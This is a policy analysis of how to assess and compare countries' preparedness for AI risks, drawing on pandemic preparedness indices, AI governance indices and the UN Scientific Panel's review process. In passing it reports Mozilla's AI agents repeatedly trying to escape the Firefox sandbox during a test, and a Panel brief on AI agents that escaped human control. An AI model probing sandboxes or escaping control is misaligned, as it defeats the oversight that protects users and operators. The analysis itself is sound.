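The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies mainly on two figures from UN Trade and Development to assess the gap between countries. According to these figures, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

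The two figures are better evidence about influence than about defences. A country absent from the discussions has little say over the safeguards on models its citizens use, but it may have a central bank that traces stolen money within hours. A count of national AI strategies would not show this, or whether a country with an impressive strategy has the budget to carry it out.

Some defences reach poorer countries without any local effort. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a user in Malawi can install the same update as one in Germany. Other defences depend on local institutions. The Panel describes an Indian programme in which AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The programme saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing care network made sure they received treatment. Defensive AI probably has the same limitation, since an alert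 about an intruder is of little use to a hospital with nobody on duty to act on it.

Rich countries have gaps too. They are short of technical experts, and the Panel cites an OECD assessment of 23 countries that found few had a strategy for dealing with disinformation. Wealth is therefore only a rough guide to preparedness. Assessors should identify which people, institutions or resources each country lacks, because a shortage of investigators calls for a different response from a shortage of computing power.

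### Counting harm that did not happen

The IPCC has had a similar difficulty assessing adaptation to climate change. It can measure mitigation in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but an adaptation measure such as a flood wall protects only one town, and the same measure may fail in the next valley. When the wall works, there is no flood to count. In its 2022 report on adaptation, the IPCC found that most of the adaptation it observed was small in scale and fragmented, with more planning than implementation.

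Defences against AI risks depend just as much on local conditions. For example, delaying payments to unfamiliar accounts may work well where most people use banks but do little where they use mobile money.

Assessors can sometimes find evidence of attacks that a defence stopped. Some years ago, Mozilla received reports of a way to break out of the protected area in which Firefox runs web pages. Its engineers changed the browser's design to block the whole class of attack instead of repairing each case. In 2026, the logs of Mozilla's own AI agents showed that they had tried this route many times and that the redesign had stopped every attempt. Although this was only a test, it is direct evidence that an old defence works against a new threat.

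Drills can provide similar evidence for hospitals. Banks rarely change their rules on the same day, so researchers can compare those that have made a change with those that haven't. If ten banks start delaying suspicious payments in March and ten similar ones start in September, the difference in their losses over the summer gives an estimate of the delays' effect.

That estimate could be too favourable if criminals moved to banks without a delay. Losses would then fall at the banks with a delay and rise at the others, even though the country as a whole was no safer. Researchers should check whether total losses also fell. They should also count the legitimate payments that arrived late, because a bank could stop nearly all fraud by delaying every transfer for a month.

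## Comparing and scoring countries' preparedness

Comparing countries helps governments judge their own results, such as whether two days is a long time for a hospital to restore its records. Governments can also use comparisons to find solutions that work, and donors can use them to see where help would do the most good. Health officials were already scoring countries' preparedness for epidemics before COVID-19, and the pandemic tested those scores.

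### Reports, visits and desk research

The simplest method is to ask each government to score itself. Under the International Health Regulations, a set of binding rules on outbreaks that could cross borders, countries report on themselves to the World Health Organization (WHO) every year. The questionnaire has 35 indicators in 15 areas, such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency management. For each indicator, officials choose one of five levels, worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. This is cheap, and officials know about plans and stockpiles that outsiders never see. But because they are scoring their own country, they may choose a higher level to win praise or a lower one to attract foreign aid.

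Visiting experts can check a government's claims about its preparedness. In the WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a government first rates itself. A team from other countries and international organisations then spends about a week in the country, questioning officials and visiting sites. The third edition has 56 indicators in 19 areas, and each indicator is scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). If a government reports that a laboratory can identify a virus within a day, the team can ask to see the equipment and the records. However, the team agrees the scores with the government, and the evaluation is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide weaknesses can choose not to invite a team.

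Researchers can also score countries without visiting them and combine many indicators into a single number, called a composite index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit did this in the 2019 Global Health Security Index. According to *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), a panel of 21 experts from 13 countries developed the framework, which has 34 indicators in six categories. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, and the average was about 40.

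Governments can't opt out of a desk-based index, because its makers use only public information and don't consult the officials in charge of emergencies. A country can therefore earn points for a well-written plan that nobody has practised, but it gets none for a good plan it never published.

### What COVID-19 did to the health scores

Abbey and colleagues compared the index with how 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were faring against Covid-19 on 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The United States, first in the world on the index with 83.5 points, came 32nd. The United Kingdom, second on the index, came 35th. New Zealand, with only 54 points, came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, where 1 means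 they match and −1 means one reverses the other, so the countries that looked better prepared tended to do worse.

This is good evidence that a high score did not protect a country in the first months, but weak evidence about anything else. The pandemic had reached some countries earlier than others, and countries that tested more found more cases, which could lower their rank. The recovery figures are also unreliable. New Zealand's rate is 124%, which is impossible, and Britain's is below 1%, probably because of missing reports.

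Visiting experts' scores predicted outcomes no better than desk-based ones. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets of scores. Despite this close agreement, both were poor guides to deaths in the first half of 2020. Their correlations with recorded deaths per million were 0.31 and 0.37, so countries with higher scores tended to record slightly more deaths.

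The result also depended on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

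Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made two corrections for 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. The first was for under-reporting, because countries with weak testing can miss nearly all their COVID-19 deaths. The researchers instead used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, for 2020 and 2021 from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation.

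The second correction was for age, because COVID-19 killed mostly old people and rich countries have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues used American death rates for each age group to calculate how many deaths each country would have had at those rates. They then divided the country's actual excess deaths by that number. For example, if two countries each had 1,000 excess deaths per million, but would have had 2,000 and 500 at the American rates, their ratios would be 0.5 and 2.

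The correlation between score and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age correction, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. Among countries with similar incomes, each additional five points on the index was associated with an excess-death ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. These results support a real but modest link between preparedness and survival, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the differences between countries.

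The link is also fragile, since it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues instead used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that those models rely more on reported deaths, which may hide the effect, but nobody can be sure which estimates are right for countries that barely record deaths. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped make the index, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

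*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* also supports the idea that poor data had hidden part of the link. Countries with higher scores had reported slightly more deaths 300 days into their outbreaks, partly because they recorded deaths more completely. After a correction for incomplete data, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths, and adjusting for age made this association a little stronger.

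Assessments of AI risk face the same problem, because a country that detects and publishes AI incidents will look more dangerous than one that does neither. In the health index, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, stronger than that of the whole index, while the indicator for exercising response plans had a correlation of only −0.12. The weak correlation doesn't show that drills are useless, because a country can earn points for holding an exercise even if it performs badly in it. These results suggest that an AI index should measure how well a country performs in drills and whether its government can carry out its plans.

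### What the AI indices measure

Several organisations now compare countries on AI. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) notes that some indices emphasise innovation and investment, while others assess ethics, governance or skills. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has an AI Preparedness Index. UNESCO offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which produces a report on one country without ranking it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers government policy, the work of civil society and documented government abuses of AI.

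Three others are closely related, so assessors should not count them as independent. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes from research institutes in Beijing, and the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) uses the same theoretical framework. Yi Zeng, AGILE's chief scientist, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University.

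| Measure | Countries | What it covers | Risk or adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF index | 174 economies | Digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, regulation and ethics | Mainly adoption |
| UNESCO methodology | Those that take part | Law, society, economy, science and education, technology | Ethical adoption |
| *Global Index on Responsible AI* | 135 | Inclusion, ethics, labour, trust and safety, public services | Rights and governance, including some risks |
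| AGILE Index 2025 | 40 | AI development, governance environment, policies, effectiveness | Both, in one score |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 | Safety institutions, rules, research, cooperation, existential safety | Risk |
| World Internet Conference assessment | 24 | Institutions, testing, verification, monitoring, accountability, cooperation | Risk |

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index mostly measures how well an economy could put AI to use, so its name could mislead a minister. A country could score well even if its hospitals had no way of recovering from an AI-assisted attack. Rapid adoption may even increase the danger, because more services then depend on systems that can fail.

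AGILE mixes the two kinds of readiness. One of its four pillars measures AI development, meaning research, infrastructure and industry, and high-income countries averaged 48 points on it, against 24 for other countries. If all four pillars counted equally, high-income countries would lead by 10 points (55 to 45). Without the development pillar, their lead would shrink to about five points, so nearly half of their apparent advantage would come from success in building AI.

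AGILE's arithmetic also fits badly with its principle that a country's level of governance should match its level of AI development. A country with little AI and few rules may satisfy that principle, but it scores poorly on both pillars. Under effectiveness, the index includes public trust in AI and the openness of a country's models, which are both doubtful measures of safety. Trust in an unreliable system makes people more vulnerable, and openness helps researchers but means the models cannot be recalled.

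The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, comes closer to assessing preparedness for harm. Its researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S down to D, on each of 22 indicators. The two highest tiers mean that "relatively stable arrangements" exist.

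Of the 24 countries, 16 reached those tiers for setting and updating standards, but only six did for incident reporting and five for controlling how AI systems are deployed. Countries have made more progress on writing standards than on some of the practical work of catching and containing failures. The sample provides little evidence about poor countries, since only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are below upper-middle income.

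Researchers for the World Internet Conference require records of enforcement or exercises before they accept that a government has carried out a rule, which is better than just counting laws. But they count only rules and reporting channels that mention AI, so a country gets no credit for a general cybersecurity law that makes every hospital report break-ins and practise recovery, even though such a law also helps against AI-assisted attacks. None of their six measures appears to record how quickly a hospital resumes treatment or how much stolen money victims recover.

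### Two countries and three ways to combine their scores

Suppose assessors score countries from 0 to 1 on impact monitoring, mitigation and adaptation. Country A gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and country B gets 0.6 for all three. An arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root. Assessors could also judge a country by its lowest score.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Higher score |
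|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |

With an arithmetic mean, a gain in one area offsets an equal loss in another, however weak that other area already is. Here, A's excellent monitoring offsets hospitals and banks that can hardly recover from any disruption. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* illustrates the problem, acknowledging that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well on other dimensions of governance.

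The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal proportional changes. Raising A's adaptation score from 0.1 to 0.2 would help its total as much as doubling any other score, so the rule rewards a government for working on its worst area. But the geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. Few assessors could reliably tell an adaptation score of 0.1 from one of 0.01, yet the lower score would reduce A's geometric mean from 0.43 to 0.20. Judging a country by its lowest score assumes that nothing compensates for a weakness, and it ignores every improvement elsewhere.

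Changing the weights can also reverse the order. With an arithmetic mean, A leads when adaptation counts for a third of the total. If adaptation's weight rises above 37.5% and the other two areas share the rest equally, B leads. Reasonable experts could easily disagree about the weight by that much.

Whether A or B is better prepared depends on how the harm happens. Suppose the scores for mitigation and adaptation were the shares of attacks that each stops, and that every attack had to get past both. In A, 10% of attacks would get past mitigation and 90% of those would get past adaptation, so 9% would succeed. In B, 40% would get past mitigation and 40% of those would get past adaptation, so 16% would succeed. A would be safer, despite its very low adaptation score.

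Suppose that criminals obtain an equally capable model without safeguards, so that mitigation stops nothing. In A, 90% of attacks would succeed, compared with 40% in B. Which country is better prepared therefore depends on how likely the safeguards are to last, and no averaging rule can measure that. An assessor who has to publish a single score should justify the choice of rule by explaining how the defences work together, and should show whether another plausible rule would change the ranking.

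Some scores should not go into such formulas, because averaging them treats every step on the scale as equal when the steps may differ. On the Joint External Evaluation's scale, for example, a 4 is better than a 2 but doesn't mean twice as much capacity, and moving from 1 to 2 may take far less work than moving from 4 to 5.

### Why the world is not the average country

Averaging countries' scores would not measure the world's preparedness, even if every score were accurate. Suppose all 193 UN members had a mitigation score, and the scores of the United States and China both fell from 0.8 to 0.2 because their developers abandoned most safeguards. The global average would fall by only 0.006, but people everywhere would be more exposed to AI risks because most leading models come from these two countries.

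Weighting countries by their share of computing power would correct this for mitigation. The two countries have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and weighting by these shares would lower the global score by 0.54. But the same weights would be unsuitable for adaptation, because Malawi's hospitals would count for almost nothing. For adaptation, the number of people who depend on each country's services is a better weight.

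Some kinds of preparedness don't combine through averages at all:

- For misuse, the least protected of the sufficiently capable models often matters more than the average safeguard.
- For a pathogen, slow detection in the country where the outbreak starts costs every other country time, however good their own surveillance is.
- For a software repair or a vaccine, one capable producer can protect people in many countries, provided that it shares the result and they can use it.

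National scores also omit how well countries coordinate with each other. If a foreign developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital and the developer may both have excellent security teams, but neither team can do much if they don't know how to reach each other. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises in only seven of the 24 countries it assessed. A global assessment should evaluate these connections separately.

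A preparedness score should distinguish how well a country protects its own people from how much danger it creates for others. A government could give its hospitals strong defences but let its AI developers release almost anything. Its citizens would be fairly well prepared, while its neighbours would bear much of the risk.

National comparisons are still useful for deciding where to send trainers or money and seeing whether a region is improving. But to judge whether the world is prepared, an assessor has to start with a risk, trace how it could spread across borders, and identify who could stop it at each stage.

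### Missing data, gaming and disputed ranks

Assessors rarely have complete data, and how they handle the gaps can affect a country's score more than the formula they use. Suppose a country scores 0.8 out of 1 on three of five indicators and has no data on the other two. Counting the gaps as zeros gives an average of 0.48, while assuming that the missing scores resemble the others gives 0.80. The true average could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.88, and the assessor should publish that range.

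The World Internet Conference records "No" when its researchers find no evidence of an arrangement, but warns that the arrangement may still exist. This encourages governments to publish, but penalises those that are secretive or have poor websites. Zeng and colleagues fill gaps in the data with estimates based on a country's past results and on correlations between indicators. These estimates may be right on average, but they will miss a rich country with unexpectedly bad defences, which is the case an assessor most needs to find.

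The same problem affects scores for private companies. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the four lowest-scoring companies were also the four that, according to Axios, did not answer the survey.

Governments that care about a ranking will learn how to climb it, most easily by producing documents. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have a national AI strategy, so having one no longer distinguishes them. Requirements for action are harder to satisfy, but governments can still game them. For example, the World Internet Conference's top tier for laws and policies requires, among other things, a penalty, ban or similar decision on a specific AI product, and a government could meet that requirement with one small fine.

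The people who calculate the scores can also come under pressure. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. An assessment body can reduce this risk by publishing its data and calculations so that outsiders can repeat the calculations, and by letting governments correct factual errors but not take part in the scoring that follows. Measures of results are harder to fake than counts of documents, although a hospital can still rehearse for a drill if it knows the date.

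Countries can dispute a ranking even when nobody has manipulated it. In AGILE's 2025 edition, China overtook the United States for first place. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on safe AI. An American official could reply that the United States had chosen different rules and was no less ready, and that Chinese public funds had paid for the research. The funding does not show that the result is wrong. The dispute is largely about whether more regulation means better governance, and readers cannot see that question from the rank alone.

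### The case for a profile

Journalists report a single score, voters understand it, and a minister whose country has dropped ten places will have to explain why. A long profile lets every government quote the part that flatters it. Supporters of rankings can also point to the *Global Health Security Index*, whose total score had some relation to excess deaths once researchers corrected the data.

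But that relationship was modest, appeared with only one of three sets of death estimates, and concerned a kind of disaster that countries had faced many times. Assessors of advanced AI have no comparable record to test a total score against. They would be asking governments to trust untested weights for risks as different as voice fraud and loss of control.

A profile covers each of those risks individually. For each one, assessors could report separately on whether a country can foresee, prevent, withstand and recover from the harm, stating the standard they used and how confident they are. Country A's profile would show good monitoring and strong safeguards, but also that its hospitals would be in serious trouble if the safeguards failed. A minister can use this to decide what to repair, which is not possible with only a score of 0.63.

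The World Internet Conference published each country's tier on every indicator but deliberately calculated no national totals or ranks. A year earlier, Zeng and many of the same researchers had ranked 40 countries in AGILE. A newspaper can still convert the tiers into points and add them up. An assessment body can expect the same to happen to its results, and could make such rankings less misleading by publishing how much each country's rank changes under different weights.

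The three methods from health would each suit a different part of an AI profile. Desk researchers can check laws and published results. Governments can report what only they know, such as how many investigators they employ. Visiting experts can time a hospital as it tries to restore its records. The UN Panel, which does no fieldwork, could then combine the findings. To keep governments from hiding a bad result among good ones, the profile should open with the most serious weakness. A minister who disputes it can invite the experts back to see that it has been fixed.

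## Reviewing, approving and presenting the findings

If a draft says that a country's hospitals could not recover from an AI-assisted attack, a minister from that country will probably ask for the sentence to be changed. Under the IPCC's rules, she could delay its approval. The International AI Safety Report would consider her objection but might reject it. The UN Panel published its first report without giving governments any formal chance to object.

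### From draft to published text

IPCC authors first send a draft to outside experts. They revise it and send the second draft to both experts and governments. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, reviewers submitted more than 78,000 comments, and review editors checked that the authors had considered them. Bommasani notes that the authors settle disagreements among themselves by argument, never by voting.

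Governments then comment in writing on the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers are most likely to read. Finally, delegates and authors meet for a week or more to go through the summary line by line. A sentence normally passes only when no government still objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing.

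The International AI Safety Report has reviewers but no approval session. The government nominees, AI companies and organisations such as RAND, the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute commented on the 2026 edition. None of them could block a sentence, because the writers and their chair decide the final text.

The UN Panel had to create its own procedure. Tony Oweke explains in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that a plenary of member states decides the rules for preparing and approving reports at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, but the UN resolution did not establish who would do this for the Panel. Guterres told the Panel's members in March 2026 that they had a few months to agree on working methods, form groups and deliver an assessment. They did so in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and over 60 times virtually.

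The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the result as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Review two drafts | Review drafts | No review described |
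| Governments | Comment, then approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers who comment | Received a briefing before publication |
| Final word | Governments and authors together on the summary | Chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Time | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year per edition | About three months |

The Panel mentions no outside review in its account of the process. It presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which was still to come. But Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said in a statement published by the United Nations that the realities in the report were "independently verified". He may have meant that independent experts had examined other people's findings, as they do in a synthesis, but nobody outside the Panel appears to have checked the synthesis itself before publication.

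Outside reviewers would probably have caught some mistakes. The Panel writes in its executive summary that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The best-known research on this question covers only the United States, starts in 1940 and gives a figure of roughly 60%. David Autor, one of the economists who did that research, informally reviewed the International AI Safety Report. The Panel also lists several papers twice in its references. These mistakes do not change any main finding, but they suggest that there was little time for checking.

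### What governments gain and lose by approving a summary

At the launch in July, the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said that the world could no longer say it didn't know. According to The National, the UN had distributed the report to all 193 member states. But a government that has received the report can still say it never agreed with it.

The main advantage of the IPCC's procedure is that a government that has approved every line will find it harder to give that reply. Approval also gives officials a reason to study the text closely, and it gives negotiators from rival countries the same wording to start from.

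Governments can still disown a report after approving its summary, however. In October 2018, governments approved the IPCC's summary on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to note it. The final decision welcomed the "timely completion" of the report, but not the report itself.

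The drawbacks of approval are the time it takes and its effect on the wording. In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council observed that approval meetings commonly ended with an all-night session, which favoured large delegations and people with stamina. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Governments have also softened the text. The 1995 draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. After a long argument, governments changed this to "discernible", and the report is now remembered for that word. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins helped lead a chapter on international cooperation for the 2014 report. In an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he complained that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on the subject. They removed whatever made any one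 government uncomfortable, including most of the explanations and examples. His chapter stayed intact, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

For advanced AI, line-by-line approval would probably do more harm than good. Most leading developers are in two countries, and a delegate from either could delay a sentence about the weakness of developers' safety tests. A body that reports every year also cannot spend several months preparing for an approval meeting. Yet the Panel's first procedure gave governments no part in the result. A reasonable compromise would be to invite written comments from every government, give the experts the final word, and publish the comments with the experts' replies. A government that disputes a finding would then have to do so publicly and give its reasons.

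### Whether consensus understates severe risks

The best-known case is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, in which ice sheets slide into the ocean faster than before, because the available models could not represent them. The IPCC stated this exclusion beside the numbers, but its 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so a reader who compared only the numbers would have concluded that the worst case had become milder. In 2013, with some of the ice flow included, the range for the highest emissions scenario was 45 to 82 centimetres.

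*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) used this case to argue that agreement among scientists had been valuable while governments still doubted that people were warming the planet. Once that was settled, governments also needed to know about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse and colleagues (2013) found that scientists had underestimated several effects of climate change, and that overestimates were less common. They attributed this to the professional norms of restraint and scepticism, which lead researchers to ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic result than a dull one.

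Consensus does not always understate risk. The IPCC's projections of average temperature have been fairly accurate, and its error about Himalayan glaciers exaggerated the danger. Its sea-level projections were a special case, because the IPCC knew they left out a process that it could not quantify. The claim that consensus understates risk is therefore strongest where the models leave out part of the danger.

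Much of the risk from advanced AI is of this kind. If Brysse and colleagues' explanation is right, keeping governments out of the drafting does not solve the problem either, because the caution begins with the scientists. Ressa told reporters that the UN Panel had deliberately required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. A danger that a third of the members consider serious might not meet that requirement.

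The evidence from AI so far is mixed. The Panel warned of catastrophic outcomes despite seeking agreement. In the 2025 biology trial, experts expected AI to help novices much more than it did, whereas a bias toward least drama would have led them to expect too little.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems in less depth. They suspect that this reflects the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. The report's contents give their complaint only limited support. Of the eight headings under which the Panel presents its main evidence, two concern the unequal distribution of AI and its benefits, one concerns human rights and one concerns the erosion of a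 shared reality. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel does not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the selection reflects considered judgement or the preferences of the people involved.

### The worry about alarm

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that the people who build AI think it could kill everyone before 2030. On 21 September, journalists at an event in New York asked members of the UN Panel about such statements, and The Straits Times reported their answers in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa objected to a debate that treats AI risk as either the end of everything or unimportant. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly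 extrapolate, and pointed out that people on the other side can shout loudly too.

Barral's employer has an interest in a calmer discussion, so her view calls for some caution. That concern applies less to Bengio, who has himself warned about catastrophic risks. On the same day, the Panel released its brief on how AI agents had escaped human control that summer, so its members were probably not trying to hide bad news.

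They fear that people who hear exaggerated warnings will stop listening to accurate ones. The IPCC's experience partly supports this. A single exaggerated statement about glaciers contributed to a crisis that led to an outside review of the whole organisation. The incomplete sea-level range could have misled people planning coastal defences, but it caused no comparable crisis. Scientists who remember both episodes have good reason to fear overstatement more than understatement, and that fear may itself lead them to err on the side of least drama, as Brysse and colleagues describe.

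An assessor can be blamed for overstating or understating a risk, but understatement does more harm to readers who have to prepare for a disaster. Assessors can avoid both mistakes by stating precisely what is known. In 2021, the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise, then stated separately that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. It attached low confidence to this and gave the reason, which was deep uncertainty about ice sheets. That statement is useful to a city planning a flood barrier, and it can't fairly be called alarmist.

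### How to print a disagreement

The UN Panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. A general disclaimer that no member endorses every point does this badly, because the reader cannot tell whether each of the 40 members rejects a different minor sentence or 15 of them reject the same important one.

Suppose that, of the Panel's 40 members, 22 expect most of today's safeguards to fail against the AI agents of 2028, 12 expect most to hold, and six think the evidence does not allow a judgement. The Panel could publish the exact question and the number of members who hold each position. As with a split over probabilities, it should also give each group's reasons and what would change its mind. A government would learn far more from this half page than from a sentence all 40 could accept, such as "the durability of safeguards remains uncertain".

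If the dispute is about a quantity, the assessors can give a range, as long as they state what it leaves out in the same sentence. "Annual losses of €20 million to €60 million, not counting attacks by autonomous agents" is harder to misread than a range with the exclusion in a footnote.

Some disputes are about wording, such as Salvaggio's (2026) objection, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, to the definition of AI that the Panel's members agreed on. The definition describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act, but does not mention the people who build or train them. An influential definition that the OECD adopted in 2019 still referred to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio argues that a text meant to be neutral has become political, because governments may copy this omission into their policies. "Erases" is too strong, since the Panel elsewhere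 traces harm to decisions about design and deployment and criticises developers for testing their own systems. But he has found a choice that the Panel presents as settled. The Panel could have let readers judge that choice by explaining what the older definitions included and why the members dropped it.

The IPCC's principles provide for differing scientific views to appear in its documents. Bommasani adds that its reports may describe alternative interpretations and attach comments recording dissent. The interim International AI Safety Report of 2024 also recorded the Irish representative's concern about its tone. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to go further and publish a threshold for consensus, a rule for minority positions, summaries of its meetings and its answers to expert feedback. Tucker's co-author Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the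 Panel.

There are good objections to publishing dissent. A government that dislikes a finding will quote the minority and ignore the rest. A company could benefit if a member it employs formally disputes a finding about its products. Publishing names could expose members to pressure at home, while hiding them would let a member dissent without defending the position. For most questions, the best compromise seems to be publishing how many members dissented and why, but not their names. The report should tell readers when a dissenter has a financial interest in the answer.

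Publishing full records of the meetings would make it harder for scientists to change their minds, because their first opinions would be public. Publishing a list of outside comments with the Panel's replies would give readers most of the benefit at less risk.

### What governments did with the July report

Useful evidence that an assessment influenced a government includes a citation, the adoption of a measure that only the assessors had proposed, or testimony from someone who took part in the decision. The fact that a government acted soon after an assessment is poor evidence on its own, because governments and scientists often react to the same event.

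The General Assembly heard a briefing on the Panel on 19 June, before the report's publication, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its rules provide for the Panel to present its findings there, which guaranteed governments' attention whatever they thought of the report. The United Nations stresses that the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body". The Panel's place on the agenda therefore shows that scientists have a formal way to report to governments, but not that anyone changed a policy as a result.

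Guterres used the launch to urge governments to agree on common rules without waiting. He was free to do so, since the ban on prescribing policy applies to the Panel, not to him. But a journalist who hears the findings and the appeal at the same press conference may attribute both to the scientists. Presenting the findings at a separate event would make the difference clearer.

The most prominent political text was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. It was signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), although much of the press wrongly reported 22 countries. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed,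 as did the president of the European Commission.

The leaders want developers to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that none of this is binding and that the thresholds remain undefined. The leaders did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to *AI*, an article on the Greek news site Enikos that relays an interview in Politico.

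The Panel's thematic brief appeared on the same day as the joint text signed by leaders of 20 countries, and dpa-AFX reports that Guterres welcomed both. Both documents respond to the Hugging Face breach, which is enough to explain their similarity. The brief is unlikely to have prompted the leaders' text, because 20 countries do not draft and sign a joint text within hours.

The Panel's July report may have influenced the leaders, though it was probably only one of several influences. Two of their demands match its findings that developers largely design their own safety tests and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The leaders also refer to warnings from scientists, according to Hindustan Times. However, the International AI Safety Report had made similar points in February, and the leaders mention warnings from technology executives too.

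| Event in 2026 | Link to the Panel's work | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, 6–7 July | The mandate requires a presentation | Governments received the findings |
| Leaders' declaration, 21 September | Similar themes, and a brief on the same day | Mostly a shared cause, with some influence possible |
| Recommendations on AI and climate information, 13 November | Press coverage cites a Panel finding | Journalists use the report |
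| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Guterres cites incidents and developers' warnings | No visible influence |

The third row comes from UA.News' *COP31 presents AI climate information recommendations*, which covers proposals launched at the climate conference in Türkiye. The article cites the Panel's warning that AI produces fluent text more easily than factual text, but the recommendations may not include it. At the summit in Barbados, Guterres cited outages, cyberattacks and warnings from leading developers as reasons for a framework on AI risk, according to WAM.

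### Washington and Beijing

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the September declaration at its launch. A country's absence from one text is weak evidence of its view. France, for example, was soon promoting its own Paris Call.

The American position on the UN Panel is the clearer of the two, because the United States voted against appointing its members in February. It has also shown it can act on frontier models without any international assessment. Its export-control directive in June led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. They fear that the Panel's low opinion of existing rules will encourage more interventions of this kind. The Panel's report did not cause the June directive, which came before the Panel had published anything.

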